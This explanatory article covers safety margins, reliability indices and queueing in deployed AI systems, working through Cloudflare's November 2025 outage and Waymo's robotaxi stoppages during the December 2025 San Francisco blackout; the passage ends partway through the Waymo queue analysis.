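# Safety margins in deployed AI systems: how routine perturbations become serious failures

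## What a safety margin is and how it is calculated

A safety margin is the distance between the conditions a system meets in use and the conditions under which it fails. The idea comes from engineering, where a bridge must hold more than its expected traffic. It also applies to AI systems such as chatbots, the cameras that help steer cars, and the software that distinguishes a website's human visitors from bots. These systems constantly meet small changes, such as a software update, fog on a road, or an oddly worded question. Most of these changes do no harm, but a few cause disproportionately large failures. Whether a change causes such a failure depends largely on how much margin the system had left.

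A system's *load* is the demand placed on it in use, and its *capacity* is the largest load it can take before it fails. The *safety margin* is capacity minus load, in the unit of the load. The *safety factor* is capacity divided by load, so it has no unit. If the heaviest traffic a small bridge will ever carry weighs 40 tonnes and the bridge can hold at most 80, its margin is 40 tonnes and its factor is 2. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, similarly explains that a factor of 2 means engineers have calculated that the bridge will resist twice the greatest load it meets in practice. A web server that can answer 100 requests per second and receives 60 per second in a busy hour has a margin of 40 requests per second and a factor of about 1.67.

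The more convenient measure depends on the case. Hansson gives the minimum distance between aircraft in flight as an example of an additive margin. Some engineering handbooks use "margin of safety" for the factor minus one, which would give the bridge a margin of 1, with no unit, instead of 40 tonnes. A *safety buffer* is a margin that a designer, an operator or a rule deliberately sets aside in advance, and several industries have rules that prescribe one.

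A system rarely has just one margin. Hansson points out that a structure may need one safety factor against permanent bending and a different one against fatigue, the slow damage from repeated stress. Similarly, a server may have plenty of spare processing power but almost no spare memory. Anyone who quotes a margin therefore has to say which load it applies to.

### Why a safety factor alone is a poor guide

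Engineers used safety factors long before they had the statistics to justify them. Hansson traces the term to a manual that W. J. M. Rankine published in 1858, and says that Wöhler, a German railway engineer, recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. Der Kiureghian writes in *Structural and System Reliability* that engineers chose the early factors purely by judgement, without explicitly considering how much capacity and demand vary. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Introduction to Probability and Reliability in Geotechnical Engineering* (1995), part of a technical letter, describes the resulting weakness, which is that the engineer has to enter one precise value for each strength and load even though the right value may be uncertain.

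The server illustrates the problem. On average it can answer 100 requests per second, but its capacity drifts, because other programs take processor time and some requests are harder than others. The load drifts too, around its average of 60. On any given occasion the margin is capacity minus load, so the average margin is 40. If capacity and load vary independently, the variance of the margin (the square of its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread) is the sum of their two variances. The variances add even though the margin is a difference, since a low capacity and a high load both shrink it. Dividing the average margin by its standard deviation gives the *reliability index*, written β (beta):

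β = (mean capacity − mean load) / √(variance of capacity + variance of load)

*Slides on The Basic Reliability Problem* (2024), teaching material from the University of British Columbia, credits this approach to a 1969 paper by the engineer C. A. Cornell. The index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero, the point of failure. If capacity and load are independent and both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability that load exceeds capacity is Φ(−β), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of −β.

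With a standard deviation of 10 for both capacity and load, the denominator is √(100 + 100), or about 14.1, so β is 40/14.1 = 2.83 and the server fails on about 0.23% of occasions. If both standard deviations double to 20, the safety factor stays at 1.67, but β halves to 1.41 and the failure probability rises to about 7.9%, some 34 times higher.

| Mean capacity | Mean load | Standard deviation of each | Safety factor | β | Failure probability |
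|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 10 | 1.67 | 2.83 | 0.23% |
| 100 | 60 | 20 | 1.67 | 1.41 | 7.9% |
| 140 | 60 | 20 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 0.23% |
| 75 | 60 | 3 | 1.25 | 3.54 | 0.02% |

The lower two rows are two more designs, with risk calculated the same way. An operator who cannot reduce the larger spread has to raise average capacity from 100 to 140 to get back to the original risk. The safest of the four designs is a much smaller server whose capacity and load hardly vary, even though its safety factor of 1.25 is the lowest.

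A failure probability also has to refer to a specific period or event. If the chance of failure in one busy hour is 0.23%, and the hours are independent, then the chance of at least one failure in a thousand busy hours is about 90%. Systems in constant use therefore need a far higher β than the one in the first row. Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026), a course note, gives a β of 3.09 for a failure probability of one in a thousand and 4.75 for one in a million. Raising β by 1.66 from the first value to the second thus cuts the risk a thousandfold, and an error that lowers it back to 3.09 multiplies the risk by a thousand.

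### How far to trust the number

Real systems often violate the assumption of independence. A surge of traffic can fill a server's memory, so capacity falls when load rises. Suppose capacity and load in the first row have a correlation of −0.5. The variance of the margin then grows from 200 to 300, β drops from 2.83 to 2.31, and the failure probability rises from 0.23% to about 1%.

Cornell's index also has a technical flaw, because it depends on how the engineer writes the condition for failure. "Capacity minus load is below zero" and "the logarithm of capacity over load is below zero" describe the same event. Yet applying the standard approximation to the logarithm, with the figures in the first row, gives a β of about 2.63. According to Der Kiureghian, a 1974 paper by Hasofer and Lind resolved the inconsistency. *Reliability*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), defines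 a generalised index for which the engineer first calculates the failure probability and then converts it into β.

The shape of the distributions is harder to determine. Failures happen in the tails, where load is unusually high or capacity unusually low, and data there are scarce. Hansson notes that test results for a material are often too few to distinguish between two common families of curve, the gamma and the lognormal. These can differ greatly at the extremes even when they are similar in the middle of the range.

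Hansson concludes that probabilities cannot replace safety factors. In standard accounts of structural mechanics, a safety factor should protect against five things: heavier loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, possibly unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Statistics can help with loads and materials. For the other three, Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

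Der Kiureghian instead treats a probability as the engineer's degree of belief given the available information, so model error and thin data belong in the same calculation as the weather. USACE leans the same way, reasoning that even a spread chosen by judgement records the engineer's uncertainty. The dispute matters a good deal for AI systems because their developers seldom have a tested theory of how the systems will fail. A calculated β is still useful for comparing two designs or finding which assumption the result depends on. But a β that implies one failure in a million uses deserves little trust as a forecast unless someone has data from about a million uses.

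### Gradual decline and abrupt failure

The index gives the chance of failure but doesn't describe how the system fails. Some systems get worse gradually as load rises, the way a radio signal grows noisier with distance. In an *abrupt failure*, performance stays level until the margin is gone and then collapses. Nuclear engineers call this the cliff edge effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary defines it as severely abnormal conditions caused by an abrupt transition from one facility state to another after a small deviation in a parameter or a small change in an input.

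A server that can handle 100 requests per second behaves much like this. At 90 requests per second, visitors notice slightly longer waits at most. At 110, the server falls behind by ten requests every second. After ten minutes, 6,000 requests are in the queue and a new visitor waits a full minute. By then many people will have pressed reload, which adds more requests.

When performance declines gradually, an operator can see it and step in. Before an abrupt failure, however, performance looks much the same whether the margin is 40 or 15, so an operator who watches only the error rate will learn of the problem too late. Operators can instead measure load and capacity directly. Finding the capacity usually means increasing the load on a test copy of the system until it fails.

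A larger margin is not always the best remedy. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on systems that contain machine learning, borrows an example from Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure is higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas at high pressure can make the tank safer even with thinner walls.

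Designers also layer several safeguards. The Swedish plan for nuclear waste that Hansson describes, for example, puts the waste in a copper canister, surrounds the canister with clay, and buries it deep in rock. Such a design relies on the safeguards failing independently. In a *common-cause failure*, one cause disables several parts or safeguards that people had assumed would fail independently, as when a flooded basement stops both a pump and its backup.

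### Models, weights and prompts

Load and capacity are harder to define precisely in AI systems than in tanks or servers. A machine-learning *model* is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output. Programmers set up a general structure with a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*, rather than writing the rules by hand. A training procedure then changes the weights step by step until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. The finished weights determine what the model does with any input, but developers cannot tell just by reading them how it will behave in a case nobody has tried. *Safety* recommends that engineers treat every such model as an unreliable component and design the rest of the system accordingly.

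A *language model* takes text and predicts what comes next, piece by piece. A chatbot is a language model that developers have trained further to reply to people. The *prompt* is the text the model receives, which usually combines the user's question with instructions from the company that runs the service. *Fine-tuning* changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to a task. Developers also train chatbots to turn down certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and a reply that does this is called a *refusal*. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do, and no separate mechanism protects it.

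An *AI agent* is a language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It works towards a goal in many steps, and the result of each step becomes part of the prompt for the next.

Any of these parts can come under load. A misspelt prompt is a load on a language model, and so is a fine-tuning run that shifts its weights. A wrong setting that gives an agent internet access is a load on whatever safeguards remain. The units for measuring these loads are much less obvious than tonnes, and often nobody has agreed on one.

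### Routine perturbations and attacks

A *routine perturbation* is a change that arises in ordinary operation without anyone trying to cause a failure, such as an update, bad weather, a reworded question or a wrong setting. An attack is a deliberate search for something that makes the system fail. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness under the EU's AI Act, similarly distinguishes adversarial robustness, a model's stability under intentional manipulation, from natural robustness, its stability under disturbances that arise naturally during use. The paper names separate benchmarks for the two, RobustBench for attacks and WILDS for natural shifts in the data, and a good score on one does not establish the other kind of robustness.

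The geometry of an image classifier, a model that assigns pictures to categories, makes the reason clear. Treat each picture as a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. The model divides this space into regions, "stop sign" in one place and "speed limit" in another, and the border between two regions is a *decision boundary*. The margin of a picture is its distance from the nearest boundary. *Safety* expresses the requirement as a formula, in which f is the model, x the original picture, x′ any other picture and d a measure of distance:

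if d(x, x′) < ε, then f(x) = f(x′)

The model must give the same answer for every picture closer to the original than ε. No useful model does this for all originals, since some pictures always lie right beside a decision boundary. The result also depends heavily on the distance measure d. Tilting a sign by a few degrees changes many pixels, though a person barely notices, so a tester needs a different measure for tilt than for fog or blur.

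An attacker looks for the shortest path to the boundary, and most other paths are far longer. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows mathematically that, if the boundary curves only slightly, noise in a random direction has to be about √d times as large as the smallest successful attack, where d is now the number of dimensions. For a flat boundary, this is because only movement straight towards it counts, and a random step in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length in any one direction. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so random noise has to be about 55 times as large as the attacker's change. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that only very strong random noise changes the answer of most networks in use, which is consistent with this result.

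Attackers nevertheless have many weak directions to choose from. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest boundary point to each of 100 test pictures, then repeated the search for dozens of directions, each at right angles to those already found. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and it usually stayed short in random mixtures of those directions too. Weak spots therefore fill a sizeable region around a picture. But all these directions came from deliberately searching for weak spots, as an attacker would, so the result gives no estimate of how often fog or a dirty lens would lead into that region.

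The √d result does not show that ordinary use is safe. Unlike random noise, fog lowers contrast across the whole picture at once, and the change can be very large. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) argues that small random disturbances do not always cancel out either. It presents evidence that harmless changes to prompts, such as typing errors and altered formatting, shift the averages of a large proportion of a model's internal values.

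In terms of the reliability index, the mean margin then shifts, in addition to any growth in the spread. Their bound on the disturbance adds the largest average shift to a term for the spread, so reducing the spread cannot make up for a large shift. The shift is not always harmful, and in some of their tasks the disturbed prompts produced better results than the clean ones.

Measuring the margin for ordinary use therefore requires a sample of the disturbances a system meets in that use, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. The sample has to be large because ordinary use happens on a scale that few attackers match, so even rare failures add up. For example, a service that answers ten million requests a day and fails on one in a million has a β of 4.75 by Duke University's pairing of β values with failure probabilities. That would be reassuring for a structure that faces its greatest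 load once, but the service will fail about ten times a day.

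## Cloudflare's bot detector and the outage of November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, filters out attacks and delivers the pages. According to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026), it handles roughly 20% of global web traffic. One of its products, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to give each request a *bot score*, which website owners use to block automated visitors. On 18 November 2025, a data file for this model exceeded a fixed limit, and for about three hours much of the network returned error pages. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, chief executive Prince (2025) called it the company's worst outage since 2019.

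### From a database permission to a worldwide failure

The model uses about 60 *features* (individual traits of a request), listed in a configuration file. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network so that the detector keeps up with new kinds of bots.

A program builds the file by querying a database for the column names of one table, and each column becomes a feature. Users normally work with a database named "default", whose data comes from underlying tables in a second database, "r0". Until that morning, a request for column names returned only those in "default". At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare deployed a permission change that also let users see the details of the tables in r0. The change was meant to allow each user's rights and limits to be checked separately, so that one user's bad query could not affect others.

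The query that generated the feature file specified the table name but not the database name. Once the r0 database became visible, the query also returned columns from r0, which added duplicate features to the file.

On every machine, a program called the core proxy handles customers' traffic, and its Bot Management module reads the file. The module reserves memory for at most 200 features, which makes it faster and limits its memory use. The new file had more than 200. The module's size check correctly returned an error, but the programmers had written no code to handle it. They had used "unwrap", which in the programming language Rust extracts a result if there is one and otherwise stops the program. Visitors then got an error page instead of the website.

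Other products depended on the same proxy. Workers KV, a data store, began to fail, and so did Access, which checks logins to companies' internal applications. Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for human visitors, did not load. Cloudflare's dashboard uses Turnstile at login, so most customers could not get in to change their settings. This was a common-cause failure, in which one file disabled both the service and the customers' means of working around the outage.

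| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare deploys the permission change |
| 11:28 | First errors on customer traffic (11:20 in the main text of Prince's report) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route Workers KV and Access around the failing proxy |
| 13:37 | The team is confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the creation and distribution of new files |
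| 14:30 | A good file reaches the network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

The recovery caused part of the lingering disruption. Between 14:40 and 15:30, a backlog of login attempts and users' retries overloaded the dashboard a second time.

### A limit of 200 against a load of 60

In the terms of the first section, the detector's capacity was 200 features and its load was about 60, for a margin of about 140 features and a safety factor of about 3.3. That looks generous for ordinary growth, since engineers adding two features a month would have taken almost six years to reach the limit.

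The permission change, however, multiplied the rows in the file. A change that adds rows has to exceed the margin of 140 to cause a failure, and a larger model with 100 features and a limit of 240 would have the same margin. Against a change that multiplies rows, only the safety factor matters, and the larger model would have a factor of 2.4 instead of 3.3. A factor of 3.3 is about 1.7 doublings, so the file could double once without exceeding the limit, but not twice.

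The reliability index would have given no warning either. According to Prince, the file had previously had a fixed size. Even if the count had varied with a standard deviation of two features, β would have been 140/2 = 70, and the calculated failure probability would have been practically zero. The calculation covers only variation that engineers have already seen, and the duplicated rows were one of Hansson's unknown failure mechanisms.

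The published figures also don't explain how the number of features rose from 60 to more than 200. Prince writes that the bad file had more than 200 features, that the file doubled in size, and that the rows in the query's response more than doubled, but doubling 60 gives only 120. *The Pulse*, the Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter analysis of the outage, describes twice as many results and doesn't explain the difference either.

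Two explanations fit the arithmetic. The number of rows may have grown by a factor of more than 3.3, for example because r0 held several matching tables. Or the file may already have had more than 100 rows, of which the model used only about 60. The real safety factor was then below 2, and the figure of 3.3 is misleading because it compares the limit with the rows the model used instead of all the rows in the file. Prince's report doesn't settle which explanation is right.

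Measuring this margin would have been easy. A program could have counted the rows in each new file, and because the number normally stayed the same, even ten extra rows would have justified an alarm. A load test on a copy of the proxy would also have shown that it worked normally with 200 features and failed completely with 201. Raising the limit would have given only limited protection, because a larger increase in rows would still have exceeded it and crashed the proxy in the same way.

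### Errors on the new proxy, zero scores on the old one

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one, and both versions received the bad file. On the new proxy, the Rust code stopped at the error, and all traffic that depended on the bot module failed. The old proxy continued to handle requests but incorrectly gave all traffic a bot score of zero.

The effect of a zero score depended on the customer's settings. Cloudflare's documentation gives the example of a rule that blocks requests with a score below 30. Under such a rule, a score of zero blocked every visitor, human or not. Customers who had no rules based on the score saw no effect.

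The old proxy therefore did less damage overall, but its failure was harder to see. A crash shows up at once in a count of server errors. A rule that blocks a visitor is doing what the website's owner set it to do, so the fault would show only in an unusual number of blocks or in the scores themselves.

### Why the diagnosis took two hours

Cloudflare was introducing the permission change to one part of the database cluster at a time. Every five minutes, the query ran somewhere on the cluster. It produced a bad file if that part already had the change, and a good file if it didn't. So the network repeatedly failed and recovered until every part of the cluster had the change, when the failure became continuous.

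Internal faults rarely go away by themselves, and a botnet called Aisuru had recently carried out very large attacks, so the engineers suspected that they were under attack. Then Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down. This was a coincidence, but some of the team took it as a sign that someone was attacking both systems.

gucci-on-fleek (2025), a user of the forum Hacker News, asked why the engineers had not started by undoing recent changes. Prince replied there that they had first believed in an attack. Once they knew the cause, they had no way to put a good file into the distribution queue, and then they had to restart programs on machines all over the world to clear out the bad one. He also confirmed that the team had temporarily disabled WARP, Cloudflare's VPN service, in London, because the errors had appeared there first and looked like attack traffic.

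Introducing a change in stages normally makes a fault easier to find, because engineers can compare the machines that have the change with those that don't. Cloudflare changed the database in stages, but each file the database produced went to the whole network, so no group of machines stayed on the old version for comparison.

### The first remedies and the outage of 5 December

Prince's report listed four remedies. Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks input from users, which programmers don't trust because anyone can send anything. It would add more global *kill switches*, controls that turn off a feature everywhere at once. It would stop error reports from using up the machines' resources, as they had during the outage, and review how each module of the proxy handles errors.

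A second outage followed on 5 December, before Cloudflare had finished this work. To protect customers against a newly disclosed security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites, engineers were gradually raising the amount of data the firewall could inspect per request from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off using a system that reaches every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reported that this caused errors for customers with about 28% of its web traffic from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC.

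The engineers had turned the tool off with a kill switch. Cloudflare had used this switch before, but never on a rule whose action is "execute", which runs a further set of rules. The old proxy correctly skipped the rule but then tried to read its results, which did not exist, and the request failed. The mistake had been in the code for years. The new proxy was unaffected this time, although in November it had failed more severely than the old one. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a blog post on reliability, still defends kill switches, arguing that complex systems will always surprise their operators, who then need ways to change them while they run.

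No quantity came near a limit in December, so nobody could have calculated a safety factor for this failure. The better protection against both outages is a *staged rollout*, in which a change first reaches a small share of machines or customers and spreads only while no problems appear. In December the change took full effect within one minute, and the automated alerts came two minutes later, too late to limit its spread.

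If a change spreads to an additional 1% of traffic each minute, and an automatic check needs three minutes to detect a fault and restore the old version, then about 3% of traffic is exposed to the fault. But a good update also needs 100 minutes to reach everyone. A file that changes every five minutes would then have about twenty versions rolling out at once, and defences against a new bot would arrive later.

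Engineers on Hacker News disagreed about whether that tradeoff is acceptable. One who has led incident responses at a large technology company was willing to keep the fast updates, provided Cloudflare could spot a bad one and undo it quickly. Another pointed out that trying to load each new file before sending it out would have caught the November fault within the five minutes available. That test would barely delay updates, but it only catches files that fail immediately.

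Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published on 19 December, promises to release configuration changes in the same stages as software and concedes that near-instant deployment is rarely necessary. Software already went first to Cloudflare's own employees, then to customers on its free plan and then to growing shares of everyone else, with automatic return to the old version (*rollback*) if something looked wrong. Configuration changes had bypassed this process. *Code Orange* also identifies two points at which a sensible default would probably have spared customers the November outage. The bot module could have fallen back on validated values, and the proxy could have let traffic through when the module failed.

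### Whether the remedies worked

The programme's first major test came while the work was still under way, when one of its own changes caused an outage. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare in blocks called prefixes, which staff removed by hand on request. To make this safer, engineers wrote an automated task. It was supposed to request only the prefixes awaiting deletion, but it left the relevant field empty, so the server returned every prefix and the task started deleting them all. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of the total, went offline and that the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes.

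As in November, an incomplete query returned far more than its programmer intended, and an automatic process acted on the result. This time the fault spread gradually, because the task worked through the prefixes one after another, and an engineer could stop it after 50 minutes, with three quarters of them still online. Most of the six hours went into repairs, and Cloudflare (2026) acknowledged that the system for releasing such changes in stages and quickly restoring an earlier state was not yet in use.

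In May 2026, Cloudflare announced it had completed the programme. A new system, Snapstone, bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors the effect and automatically rolls back the change if necessary. If a machine cannot read a new file, it keeps the last good one. If it has none, traffic either passes unchecked or stops, depending on what the engineers chose for that product. Programmers may no longer use "unwrap" outside tests and build scripts, and an AI reviewer flags violations. Cloudflare claims the November fault would now reach only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

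The claim is plausible because each measure addresses a specific step in the November failure. But it is Cloudflare's own assessment, and the company says the new procedure covers internal configuration changes "in most cases" without listing the exceptions. Later incidents neither confirm nor refute the claim. Tech Times reports that in June 2026 faulty hardware in Dallas caused 20 minutes of errors, mostly at that location, and that a certificate problem came back days after Cloudflare had fixed it. Exame's *O que é a Cloudflare* (2026) reported connection errors with global impact on 12 June but gave no cause. According to International Business Times' *Cloudflare Down* (2026), users reported problems again on 3 September, but Cloudflare denied any significant disruption.

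That the outage has not recurred so far is also weak evidence of improvement. Prince writes that no other outage in more than six years had stopped most of the core traffic. At a rate of one such outage every six years, the chance of going five months without one is about 93% even if nothing has improved.

### Whether this was just a software bug

Many programmers on Hacker News blamed the "unwrap" and saw nothing specific to AI in the outage. The cause of the failure supports this view, since it was neither the model's learned weights nor unusual traffic. A plain list of blocked addresses would have done the same damage if it had grown past a fixed limit in the same code. The December outage involved the same near-instant distribution, but it started in ordinary firewall rules and involved no model.

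Machine learning did contribute to the conditions for the outage, though. Bots keep changing, so Cloudflare constantly updated the detector's data and sent it everywhere at once. Because Cloudflare treated these updates as data, they skipped the stages that every software release went through, even though a new feature file can alter the proxy's behaviour as much as new code. The list of features also came automatically from a database's description of its own tables, so a change to permissions could alter the model's inputs without anyone editing the model. Products without machine learning can also need constant updates, however. gucci-on-fleek compared the outage to the one that the security company CrowdStrike caused in 2024, which also involved a bad data file in a product that needs frequent updates against attackers.

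Using a model does change what a staged rollout has to monitor. Server errors would have exposed the crash on the new proxy within minutes, but not the scores of zero on the old one, where requests did not end in errors. To catch that fault, Cloudflare would have to monitor the scores as well, for instance by checking whether the share of traffic scoring below 30 suddenly jumps. But a real wave of bots produces the same jump, so an automatic rollback could remove a good update when customers need it most.

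## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis passed through thousands of the dark signals without trouble, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation first. In the early evening, these requests came in faster than the workers could answer them. Cars stood still at junctions and in traffic lanes, and some held up an ambulance, fire crews and buses.

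### Remote workers as a reserve

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, so the car stops and crosses when its turn comes. If the software's confidence is low, it sends a request to Remote Assistance, whose staff advise the cars but don't steer them. Waymo (2026) explained the procedure in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service. The car waits until a worker handles the request, usually promptly.

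At a January hearing, Waymo's lawyer said the company had set up these checks early in its deployment and had deliberately biased them towards asking (transcript in CPUC's *Prehearing Conference*, 2026). The checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

The remote workers are a reserve for cases the software can't settle alone. Their load is the number of requests they receive per minute, and their capacity is the number they can answer per minute. Each car Waymo adds to its fleet raises the load, but the capacity grows only if Waymo adds workers or they answer faster.

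### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The city gave its own account two weeks after Waymo's filing, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also speaks for the fire, police and emergency management departments. Together the two filings give this sequence:

| Time (PM) | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | First signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have few problems | Waymo |
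| 2:20 | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual level | Waymo |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a Waymo car stops it on the way | SFMTA |
| 5:32 | Fire crews set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one unit | SFMTA |
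| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 | Reports of problem cars reach their peak | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They logged 1,593 "stoppage events", the Commission's term for stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo reports that the car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops and that people had to retrieve it after the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals, just under 4% of the stops, which is consistent with Waymo's figure. SFCTA also states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it mistakes stops for vehicles, since only 829 cars were in the area and they averaged almost two stops each.

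Waymo cautions that not all these stops happened at dark signals. Some came from congestion, erratic drivers or ordinary situations such as a crowded merge. The company also says it can't always tell whether a car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop.

The number of stops at dark signals is therefore below 1,593, but nobody outside Waymo knows by how much. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the days after the blackout, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every stop had delayed a different crossing, more than three quarters of the crossings would have gone ahead without a stop. But that average combines a quiet afternoon with a bad evening. The 96% figure also doesn't distinguish a car that drove on after two minutes from one that drove on after fifty. At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo's representatives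 declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

### The city's account

Between about 3 PM and 8 PM, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to the city's filing, the caller was on hold for most of it, though KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports the full 53 minutes as hold time. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

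The city found three incidents in which Waymo cars affected the fire department. At the substation, firefighters had to move a car to make room for more units. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and the filing doesn't record the effect on the patient. Near Grant Avenue, the first unit reached the fire within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another unit. A dispatcher who called Waymo about it was still on hold at 5:53 PM, 21 minutes after the city first told the robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

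The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

Staff kept these records to run emergency services, and SFMTA doesn't claim that they measure Waymo's effect precisely. The count is probably too low, because staff often had no time to write things down during the blackout. But the power cut itself also caused disruption. Emergency calls rose by about 40% over an average day, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars. The rise from six incidents to 42 supports the claim that Waymo made the emergency harder to manage, but the three fire department cases are better evidence because they have times and places.

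The two accounts differ in places. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city had documented at least four such incidents. Waymo also reported few problems at dark signals before 5 PM, yet the first blocked fire crew and the first hotline calls came earlier. Both can be true, because one badly placed car can block a fire engine while the rest of the fleet runs normally.

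Dispatchers had also had trouble with the hotline before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, they made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

### How many people were answering

Waymo hasn't said how many remote workers were on duty during the blackout. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a figure of about 70 worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, but that was on 17 February 2026, two months later. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that the workers are in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a US-based team for crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle.

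That is about one worker for every 43 vehicles, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. If 70 people were also on duty on 20 December and dropped all their other work, each would have had to look after about 12 of the 829 cars.

Whether one worker is enough for 43 cars depends on how often the cars need help and how long each request takes to handle. If each car needs one minute of help every two hours, 43 cars keep the worker busy 36% of the time. If each needs a minute every 40 minutes, they would require 108% of the worker's time, and waits would keep getting longer.

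### Why waits grow suddenly

The simplest model of a queue has one worker, requests that arrive at random, and answers that vary in length. Let u be the share of capacity in use, which is the number of requests per minute divided by the number the worker can answer per minute. The average wait W, measured in average answer times, is then

W = u / (1 − u)

The formula follows from counting the requests in the system in two ways. A new request waits for all those ahead of it. In this model each of them, including the one in progress, takes one more answer time on average, so W equals the average number of requests present. That number also equals the arrival rate, u requests per answer time, multiplied by the average time a request spends in the system, which is W waiting plus 1 being answered. So W = u(W + 1), which gives the formula.

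When load rises from 80% to 95% of capacity, an increase of less than a fifth, the average wait grows almost fivefold, from 4 answer times to 19.

Waymo has many workers, and any free one can presumably take the next request. For this case there is a standard extension called the Erlang C formula. The table compares one worker with 70 who share a queue, with waits again in answer times:

| Share of capacity in use | Wait with one worker | Wait with 70 workers |
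|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.003 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.16 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.3 |
| Above 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

If each answer takes a minute and 70 workers are answering, cars wait about ten seconds at 95% of capacity. A large team is far more efficient than a single worker, but an operator who watches only the waiting times gets much less warning of overload, and will see almost nothing until the last few percent of capacity. This makes the failure abrupt in the sense of the first section. It may also explain why Waymo noticed little for five hours and then had a serious problem within an hour, though the company hasn't published the request rates that could confirm this.

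When requests exceed 100% of the workers' capacity, the backlog grows steadily. In an invented example, 70 workers answer one request a minute each, and a blackout raises arrivals to 84 a minute, so the backlog grows by 14 a minute. After 55 minutes, the time between Waymo's surge in requests and its suspension of service, 770 requests are waiting and a new one has to wait 770/70 = 11 minutes. A fleet of 829 cars could not keep sending requests at this rate, because a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again. The queue would level off earlier, with a large part of the fleet standing still.

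Stopping new passengers from arriving doesn't empty such a queue immediately either. If requests in the example fall to 56 a minute, the backlog shrinks by 14 a minute and takes another 55 minutes to clear. An operator who reduces the load after only ten minutes has 140 requests to clear, which takes ten minutes. The city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. This is consistent with a slow recovery, although many cars also still had to park or return to the depot.

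Delays in a real queue can be longer than the formula predicts because the cars block one another. Answering the last car's request doesn't help until the first car in the jam moves. Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor sorting of requests can add to the delays caused by a shortage of workers. He called this speculation, and Waymo has not confirmed it, but the company later introduced a system for setting priorities.

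### When every car asks at once

On an ordinary day, cars request help mostly independently of one another. Continuing the invented example, suppose 840 cars each have a 5% chance of requesting help in any given minute. They make 42 requests a minute on average, with a standard deviation of √(840 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 6.3. With a capacity of 70 requests a minute, the safety factor is 1.67 and the reliability index β is (70 − 42)/6.3, or about 4.4. Under a normal distribution, requests would exceed capacity in about one minute out of 200,000, so someone planning from ordinary days would consider the reserve ample.

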